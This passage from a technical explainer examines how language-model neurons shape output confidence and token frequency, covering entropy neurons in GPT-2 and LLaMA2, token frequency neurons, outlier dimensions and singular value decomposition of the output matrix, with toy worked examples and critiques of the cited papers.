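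The two papers also give different figures for how often neuron 2123 is active. With a cutoff of 0.1, it is active on 11.3% of tokens in the first paper and 70.9% in the second. The second also counts activations below −0.1, which could explain part of the gap. But the figures still differ at a cutoff of 1.0 (6.2% and 11.3%), where counting negative activations has no effect because GeLU never outputs values as low as −1.0.

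All of this evidence comes from one model with 124 million parameters and one kind of text. Balogh looked for the pattern in GPT-2 Medium and Large and found no clear sign of it, but used the same neuron numbers as in GPT-2 Small. Neuron 2123 in another model is unrelated to neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Small, so this test was very unlikely to find the pattern even if it exists. Balogh predicts that larger models have the same structure in their last layer. Testing this would require repeating the search from scratch in each model and, in a gated model, deciding which sign of activation counts as active.

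## Finding neurons that change confidence through the final normalization

A few neurons have very large output weights but almost no vocabulary effect. Gurnee and colleagues found one in GPT-2 Medium, neuron 945 in layer 23 (the last), while examining the neurons with the largest weight norms (the longest weight vectors). They expected such neurons to be important because weight decay penalizes large weights during training. Most of these neurons responded to the token that marks the beginning of a text. Neuron 945 has the 15th largest norm in the model, but its vocabulary effect has the lowest variance of any neuron's. No later layer can use its output either, so it seems unable to affect the prediction.

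Gurnee and colleagues proposed that the neuron works through the final normalization. The neuron makes the hidden state longer, the normalization divides by a larger number, and all the logits shrink together. This spreads the prediction out without favouring any token, much as raising the softmax temperature does. They named such neurons entropy neurons. Katz and Belinkov had described similar neurons in 2023 but, according to Stolfo and colleagues, suspected that these neurons added a constant bias to the hidden state.

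### From a longer hidden state to a flatter prediction

For example, the toy model's third coordinate has the column (1, 1, 1, 1), so it has no direct effect on the probabilities. The hidden state starts at (1, 1, 1), which has an RMSNorm scale of 1. An entropy neuron with output weights (0, 0, 1) and an activation of 2.16 then raises the third coordinate to 3.16. The squares of the coordinates now add up to 12 instead of 3, so their average is 4 and the scale is 2. The normalized hidden state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1.58), so the first two coordinates contribute half as much as before.

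| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 2 | 1 | 0.644 | 0.455 |
| glass | 1 | 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.276 |
| bowl | 0 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| the | −1 | −0.5 | 0.032 | 0.102 |

The logits leave out the amount all four tokens share. Entropy rises from 0.948 to 1.245, while the tokens stay in the same order. Direct logit attribution would attribute none of this change to the neuron, because the method holds the normalization scale fixed.

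More generally, suppose a neuron adds a vector $c$ that the centred output matrix maps to zero. If $h$ is the hidden state without the neuron, $s$ its scale and $d$ its number of coordinates, then the new scale $s'$ satisfies

$$s'^2 = s^2+\frac{2\,h\cdot c+\lVert c\rVert^2}{d},$$

and the neuron multiplies every difference between two logits by $s/s'$.

By this formula, entropy neurons need large weights because a small contribution barely changes the scale. If $c$ is perpendicular to the hidden state $h$ and a tenth as long, the scale rises by only 0.5%. To halve the logits, a perpendicular $c$ must be 1.7 times as long as $h$. When $c$ is perpendicular, it affects the scale only through its squared length, so a gated neuron would flatten the prediction whether its activation is positive or negative.

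When $h\cdot c$ is negative, the neuron can instead shorten the hidden state and make the model more confident. If the toy neuron's output weights were (0, 0, −1), an activation of 1 would set the third coordinate to zero and lower the entropy to 0.81. An activation of 2 would leave the entropy unchanged at 0.95, and an activation of 3 would raise it to 1.13. So the weights alone don't determine whether an entropy neuron raises or lowers confidence.

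GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which changes two details. A neuron that adds the same amount to every coordinate can't change the scale, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean before computing the scale. The logits from the fixed vector $\beta$ don't shrink with the rest, so the prediction flattens towards the one that $\beta$ alone would give, and some tokens could change rank.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the proposal by fixing neuron 945's activation at a series of values and comparing the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the normalization scale and the entropy, but mostly left the rank of the correct next token unchanged. The loss rose or fell depending on whether the model had been underconfident or overconfident.

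They also found a neuron in layer 22 that writes in nearly the opposite direction to neuron 945 (their output weights have a cosine similarity of −0.886). Raising its activation reduced the scale and the average entropy. This is what the formula predicts if the hidden state usually has a positive component along neuron 945's output weights.

In some cases, however, raising neuron 945's activation lowered the entropy. Gurnee and colleagues took this as a sign that the true mechanism may be more complicated. The same mechanism could also produce this result if the hidden state pointed away from the neuron's output weights. They also raise a stronger caveat, which is that forcing a neuron's activation high shows what the neuron could do, but the model may not use it that way on ordinary text.

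### Searching the weights

Stolfo and colleagues turned this observation into a search that works on any model with a final normalization:

1. Compute the norm of each last-layer neuron's output weights and look for large values.
2. Among these, look for neurons whose output weights have nearly the same cosine similarity with every token's vector.
3. Measure how much of each neuron's output weights lies in the directions that the output matrix shrinks most.
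4. Ablate each candidate twice, once letting the normalization scale change and once holding it fixed, and compare the effects.

The measure for step 2 is the variance, over the vocabulary, of the normalized vocabulary effect:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{out})=\mathrm{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{u_t\cdot w_{out}}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert w_{out}\rVert}\right).$$

This measure divides by the length of the output weights, so it doesn't depend on the neuron's norm, which step 1 already covered. A low value can mean the neuron barely moves any logit or moves them all by about the same amount, and neither changes the probabilities much.

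For step 3, singular value decomposition writes the output matrix as $W_U=U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are orthogonal directions in the space of hidden states, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ give the factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks each direction. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around number 755 of 768. That leaves about a dozen directions in which even a large vector barely changes the logits. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions the effective null space. (A true null space would have singular values of exactly zero.)

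If $V_0$ holds the $k$ weakest directions, the share of a neuron's norm that lies in them is

$$\rho=\frac{\lVert V_0^\top w_{out}\rVert}{\lVert w_{out}\rVert}.$$

Stolfo and colleagues used $k=12$ for GPT-2 Small and $k=40$, about 1% of the directions, for LLaMA2 7B. The baseline is the $\rho$ of a random vector, about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.125 for GPT-2 Small and 0.10 for LLaMA2 7B. The toy entropy neuron has a $\rho$ of 1, because centring turns the third column into zeros.

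The six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues identified in GPT-2 Small write almost entirely to the effective null space. One of them is neuron 2123 of the last layer, which Balogh calls the exception handler. Its list of top tokens therefore reflects only the small part of its output weights outside that space, and is a poor guide to what the neuron does. The same is probably true of Balogh's seven consensus neurons as a group, because their average output weights point in nearly the same direction as those of neuron 2123.

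The effective null space is surprising because it reduces the model's capacity to distinguish tokens. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout is the cause. Dropout randomly sets values to zero during training, which favors storing information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether dropout was applied to the hidden state during training. The version with dropout had lower singular values overall, and the gap was widest for the smallest ten or so. This supports the idea for one small model, but they don't claim that entropy neurons require dropout.

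### Total and direct effects

The weights make a neuron a candidate, and the ablations in step 4 test whether it really acts through the normalization. Let $h$ now be the full final hidden state and $h^{-i}$ the same state after replacing neuron $i$'s activation with its average. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, $\mathrm{LN}$ for the final normalization, and $\mathrm{LN}_s$ for a version that keeps dividing by the scale $s$ of the original $h$. The total and direct effects are

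$$\mathrm{TE}(i)=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(W_U\mathrm{LN}(h))-\mathcal{L}(W_U\mathrm{LN}(h^{-i}))\bigr|,$$

$$\mathrm{DE}(i)=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(W_U\mathrm{LN}(h))-\mathcal{L}(W_U\mathrm{LN}_s(h^{-i}))\bigr|,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens of text. The share of the effect that goes through the scale is $1-\mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$.

Suppose the toy entropy neuron has an average activation of zero and the correct token is *cup*. Ablating the neuron with the scale held at 2 doesn't change the loss, so the direct effect is zero. Letting the scale fall back to 1 changes the loss by 0.347, so the share of the effect that comes through the scale is 1. For an ordinary neuron, the share would be close to zero, because ablating it has much the same effect whether or not the scale can change.

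Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. The total and direct effects differed substantially for the entropy neurons but not significantly for the random ones. In some cases, an entropy neuron's direct effect was only a small fraction of its total effect. In LLaMA2 7B, they ablated the last-layer neurons over 4,000 tokens and found a group whose ablation changed the entropy but rarely changed the most likely token.

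The share of a neuron's effect that goes through the final normalization varies a lot between models. It is around 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Gemma 2B and the two Pythia models tested. In those three, more than half of the effect of even the best candidates bypasses the normalization, so being an "entropy neuron" is a matter of degree. The share should be read alongside the total effect, because a neuron that barely affects the loss can still have a high share. The share can also be negative when a neuron's direct effect and its effect on the scale partly cancel.

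### Repeated text

Repeated text is useful for studying entropy neurons because it makes the model very confident. When a passage occurs a second time, attention heads called induction heads look up what followed the current token the first time and predict it again. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 200-token inputs, each made by duplicating 100 tokens of web text (the main text reports 100 inputs, an appendix 500). Loss and entropy fell sharply in the second half, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

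They then clipped the neurons one at a time, lowering a neuron's activation to its average from the first half whenever it exceeded that average. Clipping neuron 2378 of the last layer reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron had been making the model much less confident. Clipping neurons 584 and 2123 slightly increased the entropy, so they had been making the model a little more confident.

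The 70% is the largest reduction at any point in the sequence, and it is relative to an entropy that was already low. A fall from 0.1 to 0.03 is a 70% reduction, and so is a fall from 1 to 0.3. The effect is smaller in natural text, where clipping the same neuron reduced the entropy by at most 20% in 1,000 web texts with a repeated run of six tokens.

One of the six, neuron 2870, is strongly active only at the start of a repeat. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that this is when copying is riskiest. For example, if a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and later "Mr." again, the second name may well be different.

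To check whether induction heads cause these changes, the researchers forced the heads to attend only to the first token of the input, which effectively turns them off. Turning off one head in layer 5 cut neuron 2378's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Turning off two more induction heads brought it close to its level in the first half. Turning off other heads from the same layers had little effect.

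Replacing the layer 5 head's output with its average over the second half lowered the activation only to about 8. That average contains no information about which token to copy, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to a general signal that the text is repeating. The signal is not enough by itself, because adding the same average output during the first half hardly raised the activation. The signal also reaches most of the entropy neurons indirectly, probably through the feed-forward layers in between.

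*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons regulate how much a model copies from its context, especially when the context conflicts with what the model learned in training.

### Do these neurons hedge?

Stolfo and colleagues interpret neuron 2378 as a hedging mechanism. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents a much larger loss when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, given "Mes", GPT-2 Small confidently predicts "otherapy" (as in "mesotherapy"). The text continues differently, and the neuron's activation reduces the resulting spike in the loss. LLaMA2 7B's strongest entropy neuron shows the same trade-off, since clipping the neuron lowers the loss on correct predictions and raises the loss on incorrect ones.

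Any flattening of a prediction produces this trade-off, though. In the toy model, halving the logits changes the loss as follows:

| Correct token | Change in loss |
|---|---|
| cup | +0.347 |
| glass | −0.153 |
| bowl | −0.653 |
| the | −1.153 |

Flattening the probabilities would raise the average loss by 0.093 if the original probabilities were accurate, and lower it by 0.111 if the flattened ones were. An entropy neuron that raises entropy therefore improves the model only if the rest of the model is overconfident in the contexts where the neuron is active. The total effect averages the size of the change in loss and ignores its sign, so determining whether the neuron improves the model requires the average signed change.

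The duplicated texts don't settle the question either. Their second half always copies the first exactly, so confidence in copying is justified, and a neuron that reduces it should increase the loss. Reducing confidence would help in ordinary text, where a repeat can end at any point.

Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a rough proxy for confidence, and that other components of a model probably regulate confidence too. They found one such group, token frequency neurons, which change the logits directly. They studied only next-token prediction and left question answering and reasoning for later work. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats entropy neurons as evidence about the calibration of output probabilities, not about how a chat model arrives at the confidence it states in words.

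### Models without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work by changing the normalization scale, they should stop working in a model whose scale is constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this on the GPT-2 models they had fine-tuned to work with a constant divisor. They ranked the last layer's neurons by norm divided by LogitVar. The same three neurons ranked highest in the original GPT-2 Medium, the version without LayerNorm, and a control fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm.

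In the original model, replacing all three activations with their averages reduced the entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, neither changed measurably. This follows almost directly from the mechanism, since a neuron that doesn't change the logits directly can't change them through LayerNorm either once the divisor is constant. But it does confirm that these neurons have no other sizeable effect. The small change in loss in the original model also suggests that the three neurons' hedging lowers the loss on some tokens, but that this is mostly offset by a higher loss on tokens the model would have predicted correctly.

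GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident without LayerNorm. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. (The paper prints the original error as 0.0019, but the confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 implies 0.019.)

The loss of the entropy neurons can account for only part of the drop in entropy, which was 11.5% in total. Ablating the top three neurons in the original model reduced entropy by a little over 3%. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the control version and got the same entropy as in the version without LayerNorm, but the two versions' losses still differed by about 0.06. They conclude that the overconfidence has more complex causes.

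GPT-2 XL fits the pattern less well. Its entropy was 2.396 originally, 2.381 without LayerNorm and 2.358 in the control version, so ordinary fine-tuning made it more confident than removing LayerNorm did. Its calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. The paper also reports that ablating the top three neurons in GPT-2 XL had the opposite effect to that in the smaller models. But it describes this effect as a rise in confidence, which the ablation also caused in GPT-2 Medium, so the direction of the result is unclear.

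### Before and after post-training

Post-training, which turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, often changes how confident the model is. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked at whether entropy neurons are responsible. In each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest norms and selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar. They then compared the selections before and after post-training:

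| Base model | Compared with | Neurons in common (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full post-training | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | Full post-training | 9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Full post-training | 9 |

The shared neurons also kept nearly the same combination of norm and LogitVar, with average differences of 2% or less. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence.

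I think this conclusion goes too far, because it rests only on a comparison of weights. The overlap makes it unlikely that post-training creates a new set of entropy neurons, but changes in earlier layers could still make the old ones active more or less often. In the models without LayerNorm, the top-ranked neurons were the same as before but had no effect, so the weights reveal little about what these neurons do. The selection rule also returns ten neurons for any model, whether or not any of them acts through the normalization. A better test would run the base and post-trained models on the same texts, ablate the shared neurons in each, and compare how much the entropy changes with the scale free and with it frozen.

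## Finding neurons that shift the prediction towards common or rare tokens

If a model had no information about the context, its best prediction would be the frequency of each token in its training text. A fixed prediction $q$ has an average loss of $-\sum_t f_t\ln q_t$ on text with token frequencies $f_t$, which is lowest when $q=f$. Suppose *the* makes up 64% of tokens in the toy model's training text, *cup* and *glass* 16% each, and *bowl* 4%. Always predicting these frequencies gives an average loss of 1.00, while a uniform prediction gives 1.39. A model that is unsure of the next token can therefore lower its average loss by shifting its prediction towards the token frequencies.

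Stolfo and colleagues checked whether this happens in Pythia-410M, a model whose training text is public. Over 10,000 tokens, predictions with higher entropy tended to have a smaller KL divergence from the token frequencies. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a sharply peaked prediction is far from any broad distribution. In the toy model, the original prediction has a divergence of 1.60 from the frequencies, while a uniform prediction, which ignores frequency, has a divergence of only 0.39. Neurons that act on frequency directly provide better evidence.

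### Measuring how much of a neuron's effect is about frequency

Stolfo and colleagues call these token frequency neurons. Their test resembles the one for entropy neurons, but it holds the logits' frequency component fixed instead of the normalization scale:

1. Take the logarithm of each token's frequency in the training text and subtract the average over the vocabulary. This gives the frequency direction $v$, a list with one number per token.
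2. Run the model on some text and record the logits $z$.
3. Replace the neuron's activation with its average and record the new logits $z^{-i}$.
4. Restore the logits along the frequency direction:

$$\tilde z^{-i}=z^{-i}+\frac{(z-z^{-i})\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v.$$

5. Compute the total effect from $z$ and $z^{-i}$, and the direct effect from $z$ and $\tilde z^{-i}$. One minus the ratio of direct to total is now the share that goes through frequency.

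In the toy model, $v$ is (0, 0, −1.386, 1.386) for *cup*, *glass*, *bowl* and *the*. The neuron with vocabulary effect (0, 1, 0, −1) changes the logits from (2, 1, 0, −1) to (2, 2, 0, −2). Its average activation is zero, so ablating it reverses this change. Step 4 then gives (2, 1, 0.5, −1.5), which means half of the neuron's effect on the logit of *the* is due to frequency. If the correct token is *glass*, the total effect is 0.673 and the direct effect is 0.716. The share due to frequency is therefore −6%, so this is not a token frequency neuron, even though it lowers the logit of the most common token. A neuron that changed the logits only along $v$ would have a share of 100%.

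The logarithm of zero is undefined, so tokens that never occur must be left out or given a small added count. This choice affects the result because $v$ gives every token equal weight. Entropy neurons can also score above zero, since shrinking all the logits shrinks their frequency component too. Comparing a neuron's vocabulary effect with $v$ helps to distinguish entropy neurons from token frequency neurons.

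In Pythia-410M's last layer, Stolfo and colleagues found neurons with a substantial share of their effect going through token frequency. Ablating them changed the divergence from the token frequencies about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, however, entropy neurons changed the divergence much more than token frequency neurons did. GPT-2's training text is not public, so the frequencies came from 500 million tokens of a similar collection of web text. The highest shares in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B were around 60%. Both models also had neurons with clearly negative shares, whose effect through frequency partly cancels their other effects.

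### Suppressing common tokens to get closer to their frequencies

Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M raises entropy and brings the prediction closer to the token frequencies. Its output weights point against the frequency direction, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model is biased on average towards predicting common tokens even more often than they occur.

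With the toy frequencies, suppose a neuron lowers *the* by 1.386 and raises *bowl* by the same amount. The table shows its effect on two predictions, one that gives *the* too much probability and the original toy prediction.

| Prediction | cup | glass | bowl | the | Divergence from frequencies | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates *the*, before | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.003 | 0.886 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
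| Overrates *the*, after | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Original, before | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 1.60 | 0.95 |
| Original, after | 0.520 | 0.191 | 0.282 | 0.006 | 2.64 | 1.05 |

The same neuron moves the first prediction onto the frequencies and the second further away. In general, a small push against $v$ brings a prediction $p$ closer to the frequencies exactly when

$$\sum_t p_t v_t>\sum_t f_t v_t,$$

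which means that the prediction favours tokens more common than the average token of text.

The neuron's sign therefore doesn't require a bias across all text. Even if a model's average probabilities match the token frequencies, a neuron that is active mainly where the model favours common tokens would still have the effect that Stolfo and colleagues saw. Their comparison for neuron 417 also covers only positions where the model's top prediction was correct. The tokens at those positions are probably more common than average, since words like "the" are easier to predict.

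On repeated text, the neuron has the opposite effect on confidence. Stolfo and colleagues ran Pythia-410M on duplicated passages and tracked six token frequency neurons. Four of them, including neuron 417, became more active the second time. Clipping neurons 417, 3412 and 87 back to their earlier averages raised the entropy, so these neurons had been making the model more confident. This is possible if the token to copy is rare and its main alternatives are common. For example, if *bowl* has a probability of 0.6 and *the* 0.3, with the rest split evenly, the neuron in the table raises *bowl* to 0.93 and cuts the entropy from 0.97 to 0.32. The same effect on the logits can therefore raise or lower confidence, depending on the prediction.

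### Neurons that matter most for rare tokens

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, first chose a set of rare tokens, then looked for last-layer neurons with a strong influence on them. To choose the tokens, they took the lower half of the frequency ranking and removed everything that a spellchecker didn't recognize as an English word. They then ranked the neurons by their total effect on a sample of 25,088 tokens of web text.

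Over much of the ranking, a neuron's influence falls as a power of its rank, which gives a straight line on log-log axes. About 87% of neurons fall below this line and have almost no influence. At the other end, 1.7% lie above it, and Liu and colleagues call these the plateau. They call neurons that make rare tokens more likely "boosting" and neurons that make rare tokens less likely "suppressing".

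The plateau develops during training. At early checkpoints the top neurons follow the power law. Later, roughly the top four rise above it, and by late training roughly the top 20 do, assuming the plot uses natural logarithms. The influential neurons' weights also develop a heavier-tailed spectrum than those of random neurons, which the researchers conjecture is linked to specialization.

A follow-up, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), changed the filter to exclude the very rarest tokens, which behaved inconsistently, and keep the other tokens below the 15th percentile of frequency. About 1% of neurons formed a plateau in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. The same ranking for tokens above the 15th percentile had no plateau.

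That contrast suggests something different happens for rare tokens, but it doesn't show that the neurons act on rarity. Models usually give rare tokens low probabilities, and an entropy neuron can change the loss most on unlikely tokens, as in the earlier example of halving the toy model's logits. Entropy neurons could therefore rank near the top for rare tokens without treating them differently from other unlikely tokens. Neither paper separates entropy neurons from neurons that act on token frequency. Repeating the ablations with the normalization scale fixed, and then with the frequency component restored, would separate them.

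The evidence on how these neurons work together is also mixed. *Emergent Specialization* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between the activations of neurons in the same group, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. Correlations, which subtract each neuron's average activation first, are much smaller, between 0.004 and 0.052. In GPT-2 Large, both groups have lower correlations than the random one. The follow-up concludes that the neurons don't form clusters, based on a score for how well a network of co-active neurons divides into communities. But the plateau neurons scored higher than random neurons in all five models (e.g. 0.39 against 0.17 in Pythia 1B). The difference was statistically significant in only one model, so it's still unclear whether the neurons form clusters.

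### Frequency and the length of token vectors

A token's frequency also affects the length of its vector in the output matrix. Lopardo and colleagues plotted each token's vector length against its number of occurrences in a sample of English text, using tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps (20 billion tokens). In the untied output matrix and in the tied matrix, length increases with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then declines. The untied input vectors had barely changed in length since the start of training, and nearly all were between 0.8 and 1.0. Each plot comes from a single run, early in training, so the pattern may differ in a finished model.

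Because dot products scale with this length, moderately common tokens would tend to appear at both ends of a neuron's token list more often than very rare or very common ones, even if the neuron's output weights were random. Comparing neurons with random directions is therefore as useful here as it is for kurtosis.

A longer output vector raises a token's logit when the hidden state points towards it and lowers the logit when the hidden state points away, so length alone can't make common tokens more likely. For the model to favour common tokens consistently, most hidden states must contain a component that lines up with those tokens' output vectors.

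### The hidden state of an "average token"

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, calculated what such a component might look like. They noticed that when they applied the logit lens to vectors that represent whole texts, the top tokens were often common words unrelated to the text. They then worked backwards from the token frequencies to a hidden state:

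$$\hat h=W_U^{+}\ln f,$$

where $W_U^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the output matrix. This hidden state, which they call the "average" token, gives logits as close as possible to the log frequencies (in squared error). The match is usually not exact, because the matrix has far fewer columns than rows. With the centred toy matrix, the result is (−0.69, 0.69), which raises *the* by 0.69 and lowers *glass* by the same amount, although *bowl* is the rarest token.

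Wu and colleagues split this vector along the singular directions of the output matrix and removed one direction at a time. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed most when they removed directions with the largest or smallest singular values. The logits of rare and randomly chosen tokens changed much less.

The pseudo-inverse divides by the singular values, but the output matrix multiplies by them again, so they cancel, and the division does not create the effect at the weak end. If $a_i$ is the unit vector of token scores for singular direction $i$, removing that direction changes the logits by $-(a_i\cdot\ln f)\,a_i$. The change therefore depends on how well the token scores in $a_i$ match the log frequencies.

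A more serious concern is that Wu and colleagues didn't centre the log frequencies. These are all negative, so they contain a large shift shared by all tokens. This shift has no effect on probabilities, but it may account for part of the peak at the strong end. It can't easily explain why frequent tokens are affected so much more than others. Repeating the analysis with centred values would show how much of the peak remains.

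The calculation also gives only the hidden state that would produce the frequencies, which may not be what the model does. A weak direction can contribute noticeably only if the hidden state has a large component along it. Some practical support comes from removing both ends of the spectrum from text representations, which improved scores on a standard benchmark by up to 14.1%.

### Single columns that favour common tokens

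There is generally no reason to expect a single coordinate of the hidden state to mean anything, but some do. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 Wikipedia excerpts. It looked for last-layer coordinates that are extreme on most inputs, meaning that their median size is within the top 1% of all values in the layer. It found 4 to 38 per model, out of 3,584 to 5,120.

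In Pythia-12B, setting the 36 outlier coordinates to zero lowered the accuracy of the top prediction from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates hardly changed it. Zeroing the outlier coordinates also increased the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When the researchers kept only the outlier coordinates, the model predicted 195 different tokens, and "the" was its top prediction for 15,272 of the 50,000 excerpts.

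The columns of the output matrix suggest why. In most columns, the values barely correlate with token frequency, but in many outlier columns they correlate clearly, either positively or negatively. A column's effect also depends on the sign of the coordinate that multiplies it. If that coordinate is usually negative, a column with negative values for common tokens favours those tokens.

Macocco and colleagues split each logit into contributions from the outlier coordinates and from all the others. When Pythia-12B predicts "States", the outlier coordinates still add about 5 to the logit of "the", much as they do when "the" is the right word. The model predicts "States" because contributions from the other coordinates outweigh this advantage. The outlier coordinates therefore act like a nearly constant bias towards common tokens. In OLMo2-13B, their contributions are negative for all the tokens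 tested, but less so for common ones. This is also a bias towards common tokens, because the prediction depends on the differences between logits.

Part of this bias comes from fixed parameters. In Pythia-12B, 20 of the 39 unusually large entries in the final normalization's added vector $\beta$ are at outlier coordinates, as are 16 of the 52 in its multipliers $\gamma$. These parameters act on each coordinate separately, so they are one way a single coordinate can come to differ from the rest. Multiplying the output matrix by $\beta$ would show how much of the preference is present regardless of the text.

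Across all eight models, common tokens are over-represented among the top predictions. On logarithmic axes, the slope of prediction counts against token frequency is 1.35 in Pythia-12B and falls to 0.74 without the outlier coordinates. A slope above 1 may partly reflect the bias that Stolfo and colleagues proposed, but counting top predictions exaggerates any such bias. If "the" had a 40% chance of coming next at each of 1,000 positions and no other token was more likely, it would be the top prediction all 1,000 times but correct only about 400 times.

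Five of the eight models fit this account. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier coordinates contribute almost nothing to the logits of the tokens they seem to favour, and zeroing them lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point. These are the only two of the eight models with tied embeddings, which might matter because a column that marks common tokens in a tied matrix also marks them in the input. However, the two models differ from the others in further ways. In StableLM-12B, zeroing the outlier coordinates cuts accuracy from 49.4% to 30.2% but makes the predictions less varied, so the coordinates must have a different role in that model.

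In Pythia-12B, the preference for common tokens appears before the outlier coordinates do. At step 500, the model already predicts words like "the" and "and" too often, but it has only one outlier coordinate, and zeroing it has no effect on accuracy. The number of outlier coordinates rises to 22 by step 3,000 and 38 by step 4,000. Zeroing them lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points at step 4,000, 3.3 at step 16,000 and 8.7 at the end of training. Macocco and colleagues suggest that training moves the preference into these coordinates so that the others can specialize in the context. No one has yet tested whether token frequency neurons write to the same coordinates, but a first check would need only the neurons' output weights.

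## Decomposing the output matrix by singular values

Single coordinates of the hidden state are only one way to divide up the output matrix. Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which the matrix acts most and least strongly, whatever mix of coordinates they need. Each component has three parts: a direction $v_i$ of the hidden state, a pattern $a_i$ with one number per token, and a strength $\sigma_i$, the singular value. If $W$ is the output matrix after folding and centring, then

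$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,a_i v_i^\top.$$

Moving the normalized hidden state by one unit along $v_i$ changes the logits by $\sigma_i a_i$. The directions all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the patterns. The toy model has two components:

| | Strong component | Weak component |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (0.95, 0.32) | (0.32, −0.95) |
| Strength | 1.73 | 0.71 |
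| Pattern: cup | 0.55 | −0.67 |
| Pattern: glass | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Pattern: bowl | −0.18 | 0.22 |
| Pattern: the | −0.73 | −0.22 |

The strong component mainly separates *cup* and *glass* from *the*, while the weak one mainly separates *glass* from *cup*.

A neuron's vocabulary effect splits in the same way, into terms of the form $\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot w_{out})\,a_i$. For the neuron with output weights (1, −1), the strong component contributes (0.6, 0.4, −0.2, −0.8) and the weak one contributes (−0.6, 0.6, 0.2, −0.2). They add up to (0, 1, 0, −1), as before, so the neuron has no net effect on *cup* only because the two components' effects on it cancel.

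### The procedure, and the choices that change the result

Xu computes the decomposition from the weights alone:

1. Fold and centre the output matrix, as for the vocabulary effect.
2. If the model uses LayerNorm, remove the direction that is equal in all coordinates, which leaves $d-1$ directions.
3. Compute $W^\top W$, which has only $d$ rows and columns. Its eigenvectors are the singular directions, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values.
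4. Sort the directions by singular value and divide them into bands of equal size.

We can read a single component by computing $Wv_i$ and listing the tokens with the highest and lowest values. Which tokens get the positive values is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both $v_i$ and $a_i$ leaves their product unchanged.

Folding can change which directions are strong. With multipliers of 1 and 3, the toy model's strongest direction would be (0.41, 0.91), which lies mostly along the second coordinate instead of the first. In the Qwen3 models, a few multipliers are close to zero, so the folded matrix has two or three directions with singular values near zero.

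Without centring, the strongest direction may have little effect on the probabilities. If the toy model includes the third coordinate, whose column is (1, 1, 1, 1), the strongest uncentred direction is (0.53, 0.32, 0.78), which lies mostly along that coordinate even though it can't affect the probabilities. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) folded LLaMA-2's matrix but did not centre it. The resulting matrix has one singular value far above the rest, and the corresponding direction tracks token frequency closely. Some of that direction's strength may come from a shift shared by all tokens.

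The width of the bands is chosen mostly for convenience. In Xu's models, the largest singular value in the bottom 5% is within 0.3% of the next one up, so there is no clear gap at that cutoff. Bands are still safer to interpret than single directions in the middle of the spectrum, because a tiny change to the matrix can mix the directions of two nearly equal singular values.

### What a narrow matrix rules out

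GPT-2 Small computes 50,257 logits from a hidden state of 768 numbers, so it cannot produce most combinations of logits. In a table with one row of logits for every possible context, each row is a weighted sum of the same $d$ columns of the output matrix, where $d$ is the size of the hidden state. The table therefore has rank at most $d$. Taking the log of the softmax subtracts the same number from every logit in a row, which raises the rank by at most one, so the table of log-probabilities has rank at most $d+1$.

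*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) named this limit the softmax bottleneck. However good its other layers are, a model can match the true distribution in every context only if the matrix of true log-probabilities also has rank at most $d+1$. The limit doesn't determine how large the mismatch must be, since a high-rank matrix can be very close to a low-rank one.

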